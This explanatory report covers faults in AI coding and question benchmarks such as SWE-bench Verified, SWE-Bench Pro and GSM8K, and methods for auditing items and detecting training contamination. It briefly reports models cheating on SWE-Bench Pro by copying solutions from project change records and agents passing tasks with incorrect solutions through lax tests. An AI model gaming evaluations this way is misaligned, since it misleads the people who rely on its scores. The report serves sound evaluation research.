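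*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks between 2013 and 2025. Nine of them (23%) reported no quality control, and about half didn't compare their dataset's quality with any other. Several took their questions from human exams, and their authors assumed that the examiners had already checked them.

### Three engineers for every problem

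The most expensive public attempt to clean up a benchmark dealt with SWE-bench, which came out in 2023 and tests models on real programming work. Its tasks come from bug reports and requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets one of these, along with the code as it stood at the time, and has to edit that code. The benchmark then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of them failed before the human programmers' fix and passed after it, so they should show whether the model has solved the problem. The rest passed both before and after the fix, and check that the model hasn't broken anything else.

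The programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests often depend on details that nobody else could know. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored a setting called "copy". The programmers decided to phase the setting out, and agreed on the wording of a warning in a discussion that is not included in the model's prompt. The model's code passes only if it gives that warning word for word.

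OpenAI and the benchmark's creators recruited 93 Python developers to find such problems. Each developer first had to pass a trial on problems that OpenAI had already labelled. Three developers then rated each of 1,699 problems, on a scale from 0 to 3, for how vague the description was and how unfair the tests were, giving 5,097 reviews in total. OpenAI discarded a problem if any reviewer rated either fault at 2 or 3, or reported another major fault. This rule discards some sound problems to make it more likely that the remaining ones are sound.

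The reviewers marked 38.3% of the problems as too vague and 61.1% as having unfair tests. Altogether OpenAI discarded 68.3%, which left about 539. It chose 500 of these, including as many as possible that would take a person more than an hour, and named the result SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. To check whether the new benchmark simply had a larger share of easy problems, OpenAI compared scores within groups of problems of similar estimated difficulty. Scores rose within these groups too, which the removal of impossible problems would explain but a larger share of easy ones would not.

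### What the 59.4% refers to

By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than half a year earlier. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Another team checked every fault the engineers reported.

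The engineers found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't mention. For example, the tests for a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function named get_annotation, so they all fail if a model fixes the reported problem without creating a function of that name. In another 26, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the description. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but the programmers had fixed three together and the tests check all three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

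OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it reviewed, but it reviewed only problems that o3 had trouble with. An unfair test can give a model trouble, so faults were bound to be more common in that group than in the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500.

Even 16.4% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate. The tests for the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently can't be impossible to pass, but they may be too lax. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents passed 5.2% of the problems in Verified with incorrect solutions. An audit that starts from failures will miss most of these problems.

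Other reviewers have arrived at lower figures. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page describing how the research group Epoch AI runs the test, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but gives the group's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems, or 25 to 50, are faulty. Deciding whether a test is unfair takes judgment, and six engineers who each look for faults will probably find more faults than a single reader would. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its machines, which is a different kind of fault.

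The 82 problems matter a great deal for comparing the best models. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the leader was already at 80.9%. A few models did pass some of them, apparently because they had memorised the original fixes. The remaining faults made little difference in 2024, because GPT-4o was failing two thirds of the problems.

One likely reason that 82 faulty problems got past three reviewers each is that the reviewers had less evidence in 2024. When models fail most problems, a failure is weak evidence of a fault in the test. By 2026, when a model failed one problem but solved most of the others every time, that was a good reason to check that problem again.

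### The replacement

In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and draws on more projects. The next day a programmer posted *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong, after auditing 100 randomly chosen tasks with the help of the AI model Claude. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked the work. One task is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address.

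Another task required a wrong answer. A program called flipt had an operator meaning "is not one of" that mistakenly worked as "is one of". The programmers later fixed this, but the benchmark used the tests from before the fix. One test applies the operator to 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4. Since 3 is not in the list, a correct program returns true, but the test only accepts false.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* came out on July 8, 2026, four and a half months after the recommendation. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

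The audit began with an automated filter that went through each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then examined those tasks in two separate ways. In one, AI agents worked inside each project's code, where they could run the tests and study how models had failed. Access to the code matters because an instruction that seems vague is often clear from how the rest of the project does things. After the agents had investigated each task several times, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision on whether the task was broken. This method identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

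In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. They had to form their own opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the agents' findings. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. They agreed with the agents on the type of fault in 74% of cases, and were more likely than the agents to find several faults in one task. The largest difference was over lax tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

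A model can still pass some of the tasks that the engineers called broken. One that scores 80.3% has failed 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken ones. Lax tests were the main fault in about 69 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 36 that had some other main fault. It may have guessed what the tests checked for, or it may have cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A high score on a benchmark like this therefore doesn't prove that its tasks are sound.

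### What the filter saved, and what it left unread

The table lists these reviews at $50 each, assuming half an hour of work at $100 an hour. The true cost may well be higher, since the engineers had to learn unfamiliar code.

| Review | Items | Engineers per item | Reviews | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building Verified, 2024 | 1,699 | 3 | 5,097 | $254,850 |
| Auditing Verified, February 2026 | 138 | at least 6 | at least 828 | at least $41,400 |
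| Auditing Pro, July 2026 | 286 | 5 | 1,430 | $71,500 |
| Auditing all of Pro (hypothetical) | 731 | 5 | 3,655 | $182,750 |

On these assumptions, Verified cost about $510 for each problem it kept. The filter for SWE-Bench Pro avoided 2,225 reviews, saving about $111,000 minus the cost of computing.

Because of the filter, OpenAI learned little about the other 445 tasks. If 5% of them are broken, the total number of broken tasks rises from 249 to about 271, or 37% of the benchmark. The filter is most likely to have missed tasks with lax tests, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts and these tasks produce few failures. This might explain why the LessWrong audit, which sampled tasks at random, found lax tests to be the most common fault, while OpenAI found them to be fairly rare.

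A small random sample of the unflagged tasks would have largely settled the matter. OpenAI could have mixed 60 of them in with the tasks the engineers reviewed, without telling the engineers which were which. This would have taken 300 more reviews and cost $15,000. If all 60 had been sound, OpenAI could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the unflagged tasks, or at most about 22, were broken. The sample would also have shown how often engineers call a task broken when no software has flagged it. Reviewers who know that every task they see has been flagged may be too ready to call it broken.

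OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because its own models take this test. A developer benefits if people blame the test for its models' failures, and can stop reporting a score when a rival is ahead. There is little sign of this in the result, though. OpenAI itself had recommended the benchmark, and some of the faults it reported, the lax tests, make models look better than they are. Someone outside OpenAI also got similar figures. This person, a commenter on the LessWrong post, checked the whole benchmark and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, because they were ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. Without the lax tests, OpenAI's two counts come to roughly 23% and 25%.

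### Flags from many models' answers

Reading every item is expensive, but reviewers can use statistics to choose which to read first. If weaker models beat stronger ones on a question, the question is probably faulty. For example, one item in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, tests whether a model will write a negative stereotype. It uses heavy slang to ask for a comic-book character, a scheming South Asian "bird" (woman) who runs a technology company. According to Truong and colleagues, models that didn't know the slang wrote about actual birds and scored better.

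Their method starts from the same grid of models and questions that item response models use. Researchers who report an average score assume that the total is all anyone needs to know about a model's ability. Truong and colleagues prove that, if this is true, the answers must follow the Rasch model, the item response formula with no guessing and the same discrimination for every question. The chance of a right answer then rises with ability on every question, so models that get one question right should tend to get any other right too, and a negative correlation between two questions contradicts the assumption.

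The sign of the correlation can be worked out by hand. Let a be the number of models marked right on both questions, b on only the first, c on only the second, and d on neither. The correlation is positive if ad is larger than bc and negative if it is smaller. For example, suppose 20 models answer a sound question and one with a wrong answer key. Twelve get the sound question right, but only one of them gives the wrong answer listed in the key for the second. Of the eight weaker models, four give that answer. Then a = 1, b = 11, c = 4 and d = 4, so ad is 4, bc is 44, and the correlation is negative. The software averages each question's correlations with all the other questions in the benchmark, and the questions with the lowest averages go to an expert.

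Truong and colleagues had experts, including two licensed medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, read the 50 questions their method ranked as most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, wrongly presents this highest figure as the result for all nine. Still, reading questions at random would find far fewer faulty ones. Vendrow and colleagues' corrections mark 88 of the 997 GSM8K questions in the study as faulty, so a random 50 would include about four. The method also led an expert to 16 faulty GSM8K questions that Vendrow's team had missed.

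These corrections can change a ranking. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom among the models compared on GSM8K before Vendrow's revision, and second from the top after it. There is less reason to rely on Hardt's point that rankings are robust when the top models are only a few questions apart.

The calculation takes about a minute for a thousand questions, but it needs answers from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, since models from one company tend to make the same mistakes. They took their models' answers from a public leaderboard, which isn't possible for a new benchmark. If every model passes a question, or every model fails it, the correlation can't be computed. And if a benchmark tests several abilities, a good question about a less common ability may look suspicious.

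Statistics also can't show an expert what is wrong with a question. In one question from a Thai exam, a doctor is running to an emergency when the national anthem starts, and everybody is supposed to stand still. According to the answer key, the doctor should keep running but take a route where nobody will see. Somebody who knew the country had to explain that the exam's writers valued outward conformity, and that running by the quickest route was just as defensible.

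The team also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, read the first 100 GSM8K questions along with their answer keys and some sample answers. People who checked its work found that about 30 of the 100 were faulty. About 28 of those were faulty only because the leaderboard's grader rejected right answers for their format, so a better grader would fix nearly all of them. Truong and colleagues report that o1 identified faulty questions with 98% precision, but these were easy questions that it could solve itself.

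### AI agents as auditors

On harder tasks, software can check for contradictions between the parts of a task. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models each task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and machine settings, and asked whether they were consistent. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, one instruction named a file of heart recordings taken 1,000 times a second, but the reference solution used a file with 100 a second. Another instruction asked for a list of drugs in chemical notation, but the grading script checked for their ordinary names. Nine subject experts had helped review this benchmark. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12 faults that Tu and colleagues reported.

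The paper's explanation is that people who have solved a task can't easily see what they forgot to mention. A language model that reads all four parts side by side doesn't have this difficulty.

Auditing with models is also very cheap. Tu and colleagues had five models audit 50 bioinformatics tasks for less than $15, or under 30 cents a task. Five engineers at $50 each would cost $250 a task. Experts had independently found 24 faults in the same tasks, and the five models together identified 20 of them. The models also reported possible faults that the experts hadn't, some real and some not, so a person still has to check them.

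In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar system on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% for mathematics and 14.1% for coding, but 41.5% for medicine and 42.2% for safety. Safety benchmarks often use a language model or a long list of criteria as the grader, and about half of their faults were in the grading.

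These rates are rough. Wang and colleagues tested their system by comparing its reports with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, had made independently. The system found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers fixed. It made 24 reports on those tasks, of which 14 matched a repair. Some of the other ten may be real faults that the maintainers overlooked, since most of the extra reports that the team checked by hand on other tasks were correct. Because the system misses some faults and reports others that don't exist, the 25.7% could be too high or too low.

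Balepur and colleagues had language models check multiple-choice questions against 19 rules that teachers use for writing exams, such as having exactly one right answer and making the wrong answers plausible. The best model agreed with human judges 82% of the time, but a program that never reported a fault would have agreed with them 74% of the time.

Most of these systems start from the task, but *TestJack* (2026) starts from solutions that have already passed, which makes it better suited to finding lax tests. One agent examines a solution and writes new tests meant to show what is wrong with it. A second agent compares the new tests with the original instruction and discards any that demand something the instruction never asked for, because those could make the grading unfair.

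An agent that audits a benchmark may use the same model that is later tested on it, or a closely related one. If the agent misreads an instruction in the same way as the model under test, it may report a sound task as ambiguous. People who run these audits can reduce this risk by using models from several companies, as Tu and colleagues did, and by having a person decide the doubtful cases.

### Removing or repairing the faults

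Benchmark authors can delete faulty items, but they need to interpret the new scores carefully. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks their system had flagged, average performance on SWE-bench Verified rose by 9.9%. That rise alone doesn't show that the tasks were unfair, because deleting any group of hard tasks would raise the average. OpenAI addressed this problem in 2024 by comparing problems of equal difficulty. Balepur and colleagues compared removing badly written questions with removing the same number at random. Removing the badly written questions changed the rankings more, moving Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first among ten models and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth.

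Repairing items keeps the benchmark at its full size but can introduce new faults, so repaired items need the same review as new ones. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, added wrong answers written by language models. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The right answer is "zero", and one of the new "wrong" answers is "does not change". Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of questions with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. They also asked three leading models to rewrite faulty questions from TruthfulQA, and more than half of the rewritten questions had a new fault.

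Either way, old and new scores are no longer comparable. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that leaderboards publish their audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score costs almost nothing if the evaluator has kept the result for each item, since nobody has to run the models again.

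## Checking whether models have already seen the test

Suppose the housing charity corrects its deposit question and publishes all 300 items on its website, with the answers. A year later, a developer releases a model that scores 92%, 15 points more than its previous one. The new model may know more housing law, but it may also have trained on the answers, if the developer collected the charity's web page for its training data. Researchers use the term "contamination" for a model's exposure in training to a benchmark's items, answers or close copies of them.

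### How the answers get out

The simplest leak occurs when a program that gathers web text for training copies the benchmark's own files. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists other sources of leaks, including blog posts and teaching materials that work through the problems, question-and-answer collections made for fine-tuning, and developers who deliberately add a test to the training data to climb a leaderboard. Restricting access to the files doesn't stop all of these leaks. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new benchmarks into forums and other datasets, and a developer who trains on another model's output may pick up test items from it.

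A model may have seen the material behind a benchmark even if nobody copied the benchmark itself. The code and release notes behind SWE-bench's tasks, for example, are public. To pass one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, a model has to add a setting called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2, while working on this task, recalled that Django had introduced the setting around version 4.1.

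Developers also rewrite web pages with language models before training on them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes training data that includes two large public web collections. About three quarters of the text the developers kept from these collections consists of rephrasings, translations into English, and questions and answers generated from web pages. If one of those pages held the charity's items, the model would train on a version that shares few phrases with the original.

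### Who gains from a leak

Contamination would matter less if it raised every model's score by the same amount, because the ranking wouldn't change. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) tested whether the increase is the same across models. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks with four options each, and made the right option arbitrary so that a model could know it only by having seen it. Singh then trained two copies of each model, giving one the answers to half the tasks and the other the answers to the rest. For every task, Singh could then compare a copy that had seen the answer with one that hadn't.

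The leaked answers raised Gemma 4 31B's score by 10.7 percentage points on database tasks and 4.3 on Python tasks. The smaller Mistral 7B gained 3.2 points on database tasks and 7.2 on Python tasks. Both models had started at about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The leak alone put Gemma about 7.5 points ahead on database tasks and Mistral about 3 points ahead on Python tasks, although neither was better at programming.

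These gains are small considering that each answer appeared 64 times in training. A model can be trained on an answer many times and still not learn it, so proof that a model was exposed to the test does not measure how much its score is inflated.

How much contamination raises scores also depends on the number of copies of the test in the training data and the size of the model. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Scores changed little with up to about ten copies and jumped at around a hundred. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, while extra training on fresh text reduced the effect. The models were tiny, with at most 344 million parameters, so these thresholds probably don't apply to current ones.

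The evaluator's settings also affect how much contamination inflates scores. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, the scores of lightly contaminated models fell by about half, while those of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40. A model reproducing a long memorized solution goes wrong if it picks one unexpected word and can't return to the memorized text.

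### With the training data

A developer can search its own training text for the test, usually by looking for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) used this method to check whether leaked test items explained why one way of selecting training text beat random selection. The researchers flagged every scored item that shared 13 consecutive words with the training text, 163 items in one collection, and recalculated the scores without them. The advantage over random selection rose from 2.05 to 2.10 percentage points, so those items hadn't caused it.

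Text search gives false alarms when a benchmark quotes public text. Reading-comprehension tests often include Wikipedia passages, which any large collection of training text also contains. A match on the passage doesn't mean the model saw the question or its answer.

Paraphrase causes a worse problem. The charity's item might say "How long does a landlord have to protect a tenant's deposit?", and a web page might say "Your deposit must go into an approved scheme within 30 days." The page contains the answer but doesn't share three consecutive words with the question. *CoreEval* (2025) cites work from 2023 in which a model with 13 billion parameters matched GPT-4 after training on reworded test items, and string matching did not detect the contamination.

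Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much the standard searches miss. They searched Olmo 3's public training data for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that teach a model how to solve a test item but are worded differently. They converted 260 gigabytes of text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings, and had a language model judge the closest matches. Then they ran developers' standard searches on these duplicates. No single search removed more than 6.5% of them. All the searches together removed 10.9% of the duplicates of CodeForces programming contest problems and 0.6% of the duplicates of items in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises.

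They report duplicates for every MBPP item and 76% of the CodeForces items, and call these figures lower bounds because the judge missed some duplicates. But the judge also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that people had checked and found unrelated. With a hundred candidates for each problem, a false alarm rate of only 1.4% would produce the 76% figure even if there were no real duplicates. A second, stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, which presumably removed many of the errors. A more reliable figure for CodeForces is 28%, the share of problems whose closest match was a duplicate, because checking one candidate per problem leaves little room for false alarms. For MBPP, the judge accepted about 40% of the close matches as duplicates, far too many for false alarms to explain.

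Embedding 1% of the text from the main stage of training and all of the later data took two days on eight H100 chips. That is about 384 chip-hours, or roughly $1,150 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. A faster tool, *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), searches trillion-word collections for phrases with similar words, and flagged 36 benchmark questions that exact search had not flagged.

Exact search also fails if developers don't apply it to everything. Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles in the data for one of Olmo 3's last training stages. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error. This doesn't show that Olmo is unusually contaminated, because outsiders can't run the same search on models whose developers keep their data private.

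The same team found that training on duplicates of some test items can raise scores on the others. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, including four reworded versions of each of 125 items from MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 items than copies trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, about half of this gap came from a drop in the score of the copy trained without them. Even so, keeping half of a test secret may not keep it clean, because training on the public half can raise scores on the secret half if both follow the same pattern.

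### With the model's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and an auditor who can read these probabilities can run the order test described in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023). The order of a benchmark's items is usually arbitrary, so a model should assign a higher probability to the published order than to other orders only if it has memorised the file.

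The auditor calculates how probable the model finds the items in their published order, shuffles them m times, and counts the number k of shuffled versions that the model finds more probable. The p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

With 99 shuffles there are 100 orders, including the published one, which is why the formula adds 1. If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than every shuffle, k = 0 and p = 1/100 = 0.01, meaning a model that hadn't seen the test would do this only one time in a hundred. If four shuffles get a higher probability than the published order, p = 5/100 = 0.05. If forty do, p = 0.41, which is no evidence of contamination.

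With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01, however well the model has memorised the file. An auditor who tests many benchmarks needs smaller values, because some benchmarks will look suspicious by chance, and reaching 0.001 takes 999 shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also use a version of the test whose p-value has no such minimum. It splits the benchmark into sections, compares the published order of each section with the average of its shuffles, and uses a t-test to decide whether the differences are above zero overall.

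Anyone who can run the model can run the test with little compute. Checking 65 files on a model with seven billion parameters took less than 24 hours. In a trial on a deliberately contaminated model, the test detected every benchmark that appeared at least ten times in the training data and none of the three that appeared once. The detection threshold was about four copies. The test detects only verbatim copies, so a model trained on a paraphrase of the whole benchmark would pass.

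False alarms occur when the published order isn't arbitrary. If a file numbers its items, or groups questions on the same passage, any competent model will assign a higher probability to that order. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's files had this problem. As a control, they ran the test on a model trained only on medical papers, which couldn't have seen the benchmarks. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the order test on several open models and concluded that nearly all of them were contaminated with tests such as XQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions in many languages. XQuAD has several questions about each paragraph, so if its file lists them together, that result may be a false alarm. The charity can prevent this in a minute by shuffling its items before publication and saying so.

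Other methods use probabilities to judge single items, on the theory that a model assigns higher probability to text it has trained on. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reviewed 50 papers on detection and showed that some of their untested assumptions can be wrong. More recent tests cast more doubt on these methods. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half the questions in each of six benchmarks and tried ten detection methods. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a question the model has trained on as more suspicious than one it hasn't, so guessing would score 50%.

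One common detection method scored 75% at first, but only 61% after the model went through an ordinary later stage of training on clean data. The contamination still raised the model's benchmark scores by about five points on average, compared with a model that had the same training without the leak. In another experiment, the researchers took models that already reasoned well and gave them a final round of training on test questions with worked solutions. One model's average rose from 48% to 60%, yet nearly all the detection methods did little better than guessing. The models had also become more confident on the half of each benchmark they hadn't seen, which left no contrast to detect. This fits what Spiesberger and colleagues saw with MuSR.

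A clean result from one of these methods is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the test, at least for reasoning models. A positive result also needs care, because *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that the right threshold can change with the model family and with how the model splits text into tokens.

### With the answers only

Many commercial models return only text, but an auditor can still give a model the beginning of a test item and check whether it continues word for word. These completion probes cost a few cents an item. They give false alarms when the rest of the item is easy to guess, such as a stock phrase or the last of the answer options "10, 20, 30", so the auditor should run the same probe on new items in the same style for comparison. They miss models that have learned an answer but can't or won't recite the question. In the second experiment by Wang and colleagues,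 a method that looks for verbatim recall scored between 50% and 57%.

OpenAI ran a more persistent version on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, in the audit that also found the faulty tests. For each of the 500 problems, it used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given the problem, the reference fix and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. After each turn, another model rated how much the response revealed about the problem beyond what was in GPT-5's prompts. Where the rating indicated strong contamination, a further check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't leaked the answer. People also reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

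All three models reproduced reference fixes or problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave an exact fix from a short snippet of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the description and the fix from only a task's identification number. This is very hard to explain unless the models were exposed to the material in training.

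The probe doesn't show how much the scores were inflated. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the models may have memorised ten problems or three hundred. A model that can recite a fix when probed may not have used it while solving the problem, and might have solved the problem without it. OpenAI says models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but problems that appear often on the internet may also be easier.

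GPT-5.2's results give a rough idea of how much memory raised its score. The model solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. If it solved all 31 from memory, they added 6.2 percentage points to its score on the 500-problem test. The true figure could be lower, because some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, or higher, because memory may also have helped on fair problems.

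The probe also can't rank the three models by contamination because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they differ in ability, and a model that is bad at reciting looks less contaminated than it is. Using the same probe to compare benchmarks is safer. On SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

The probe needed up to 22,500 exchanges (500 problems, three models, 15 turns). If running and judging each exchange cost ten cents, the total would be at most $2,250, which a university group could afford.

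### New questions

Comparing a model's scores on published items with its scores on new or reworded ones is the only check here that estimates how much having seen the test raises the model's score. In an early example from 2023, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten old Codeforces problems and none of ten recent ones.

Rewording test items is cheaper than writing new ones, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed the numbers, their contaminated models did no better than clean ones, so comparing scores on the original and reworded problems would have correctly measured the gain from contamination. In Singh's experiment, the gain averaged 6.3 points on both the original and reworded tasks, and 4.1 points remained after larger changes to the structure. The results probably differ because Schaeffer's models had memorised long solutions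 word for word, whereas Singh's only had to remember which option went with a task's code, and that link was the same in every version. A multiple-choice test with short answers is closer to Singh's case, so a model may keep its advantage on reworded items.

New items avoid this but may be harder than the old ones. An evaluator can correct for that with a model that finished training before the benchmark came out. Suppose the charity's lawyers write 100 new items. The suspect model gets 90% on the published items and 78% on the new ones, a drop of 12 points. An older model, which can't have seen either set, gets 70% and 65%. So the new items seem to be about 5 points harder, and about 7 points of the suspect model's score on the published items look like inflation. This assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores equally, which is more plausible if they have similar ability.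 At half an hour per item, writing and checking the new items takes 50 hours of lawyers' time.

The estimate may still be too low, because if the lawyers copy the style of the published items closely, the leak may raise scores on the new items too, as happened with the unseen MuSR items. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest also reporting the model's score on a related benchmark where it performs well above chance. A jump on the charity's test without any improvement on another test of housing law would be suspicious.

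An evaluator can do all of this without access to the training data. The cheapest step is to compare the benchmark's publication date with the model's training cutoff, since a model can't have trained on a file that didn't exist yet. Completion probes come next, then new test items if there is money for them. If the model's weights are public, the order test is worth a day of computing. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends recording what kind of contamination the auditor looked for, what access the auditor had and how often the method gives false alarms. All of these methods check only past training, so a benchmark that passes today may fail with the next model.

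### Keeping the test out of the training data

Benchmark authors can also try to prevent leaks. The table compares the main choices.

| Choice | What it prevents | Whom readers have to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker string in every file | Accidental training on the original files | Developers, to filter out marked files | Almost nothing |
| Held-out set | Training on the items before anyone uses them | The benchmark author | Outsiders can't look for faulty items |
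| Regularly renewed items | Training on the current items in advance | The author, until the items come out | Writing and checking items for every round |
| Sealed test site | Recording of the items by developers during a run | The operator of the site | Secure machines and staff |

A marker string is a long random code that benchmark authors put in a file so that developers can recognize the file and leave it out of training. It costs nothing, so every author should include one. But somebody who discusses a question on a blog won't copy the code, so the question can still end up in training data. OpenAI also recommends putting a password on published files, which stops programs that collect web text but doesn't stop people.

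Held-out items can leak when they are used, because an evaluator testing a commercial model must send every item to the company that runs it, and the company may keep a record. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues point out that this makes AI harder to test than people, who forget most exam questions and have few ways to spread them. Scale AI, which runs the private SEAL leaderboards, excludes models that may have seen its prompts in this way.

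Benchmark maintainers can assume that items will leak and replace them regularly. LiveBench, a general test for language models, does this every month. Scores from different months therefore come from different questions, and each new batch can introduce the faults described in the previous section. Replacing items also doesn't prevent cheating during a run, such as the copying from project records on SWE-Bench Pro.

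### Secret questions and outside checks

Keeping a test secret helps prevent models from seeing it in advance, but it also shields the test's author from criticism. Truong and colleagues propose that authors keep a benchmark's content private, including the items, answers and scoring rules, but publish its design, meaning the construct it is intended to measure and the evidence that its scores do so. They base this proposal on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose publisher guards the questions but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

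Existing benchmarks differ in how much they publish. HELM, from Stanford, publishes nearly everything, so anyone can check it or train a model on it. SEAL, from Scale AI, keeps its data secret, but Scale AI also sells training data to developers, who might benefit if that data resembles the test data. In Chatbot Arena, users ask their own questions and vote on the answers, which makes the test hard to memorise. However, Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of one model there and published only the best.

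The proposal is sensible for the items but less so for the scoring. Outsiders found most of the faults in the previous section because they could read the questions, the answers or the grading code. A published study of the construct would not reveal that a test accepts only a wrong answer. An author can usually publish the grading software without giving away the items, and can let a few outside experts read the items if they agree to keep them confidential. Truong and colleagues also mention the opposing view that authors should make everything public and deal with contamination by adding new items.

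Another compromise is to keep the questions secret during the test and publish them afterwards. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype called PeerBench that works this way. Independent test-writers, called validators, each write a private set of questions. Before testing any model, a validator publishes a hash of the set, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. The validator then runs the models and publishes hashes of their answers too. A public source of random numbers determines which questions are revealed immediately, so that other validators can check them against the hashes and rerun them. The round ends after about a month, when everything becomes public and those questions are no longer used for scoring.

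The hashes prove that a validator didn't swap questions after seeing the results, but not that the questions were good or that the validator didn't show them to someone at an AI company beforehand. To discourage both problems, PeerBench relies on reviews by other validators and on deposits that dishonest validators lose. Its designers want models to run in a sealed environment, but in the prototype validators send questions to services run by the model providers, who could record them during the round.

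Using each question only once is also expensive, since every round needs new questions and, as with GSM1k, many drafts will fail the checks. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that good questions are hard to write. They would like to reuse some, but leave that problem to future work, along with finding a fair way to combine the validators' scores. They suggest that submission fees and public money could cover the running costs, and that an existing neutral body could host the tests.

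In July 2026 NIST (2026), the US government's standards agency and one of the bodies they name, launched its own program, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Data providers give NIST an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the models on its own closed system and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The data provider gets a test of leading models without building the equipment, and developers can compare their models on data that none of them has trained on.

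NIST has tested face recognition software on secret data for years, and Truong and colleagues attribute its reputation partly to its lack of a commercial stake in the results. Readers of AITE's scores still have to trust NIST to find the faulty items, but not a company that sells models or training data.

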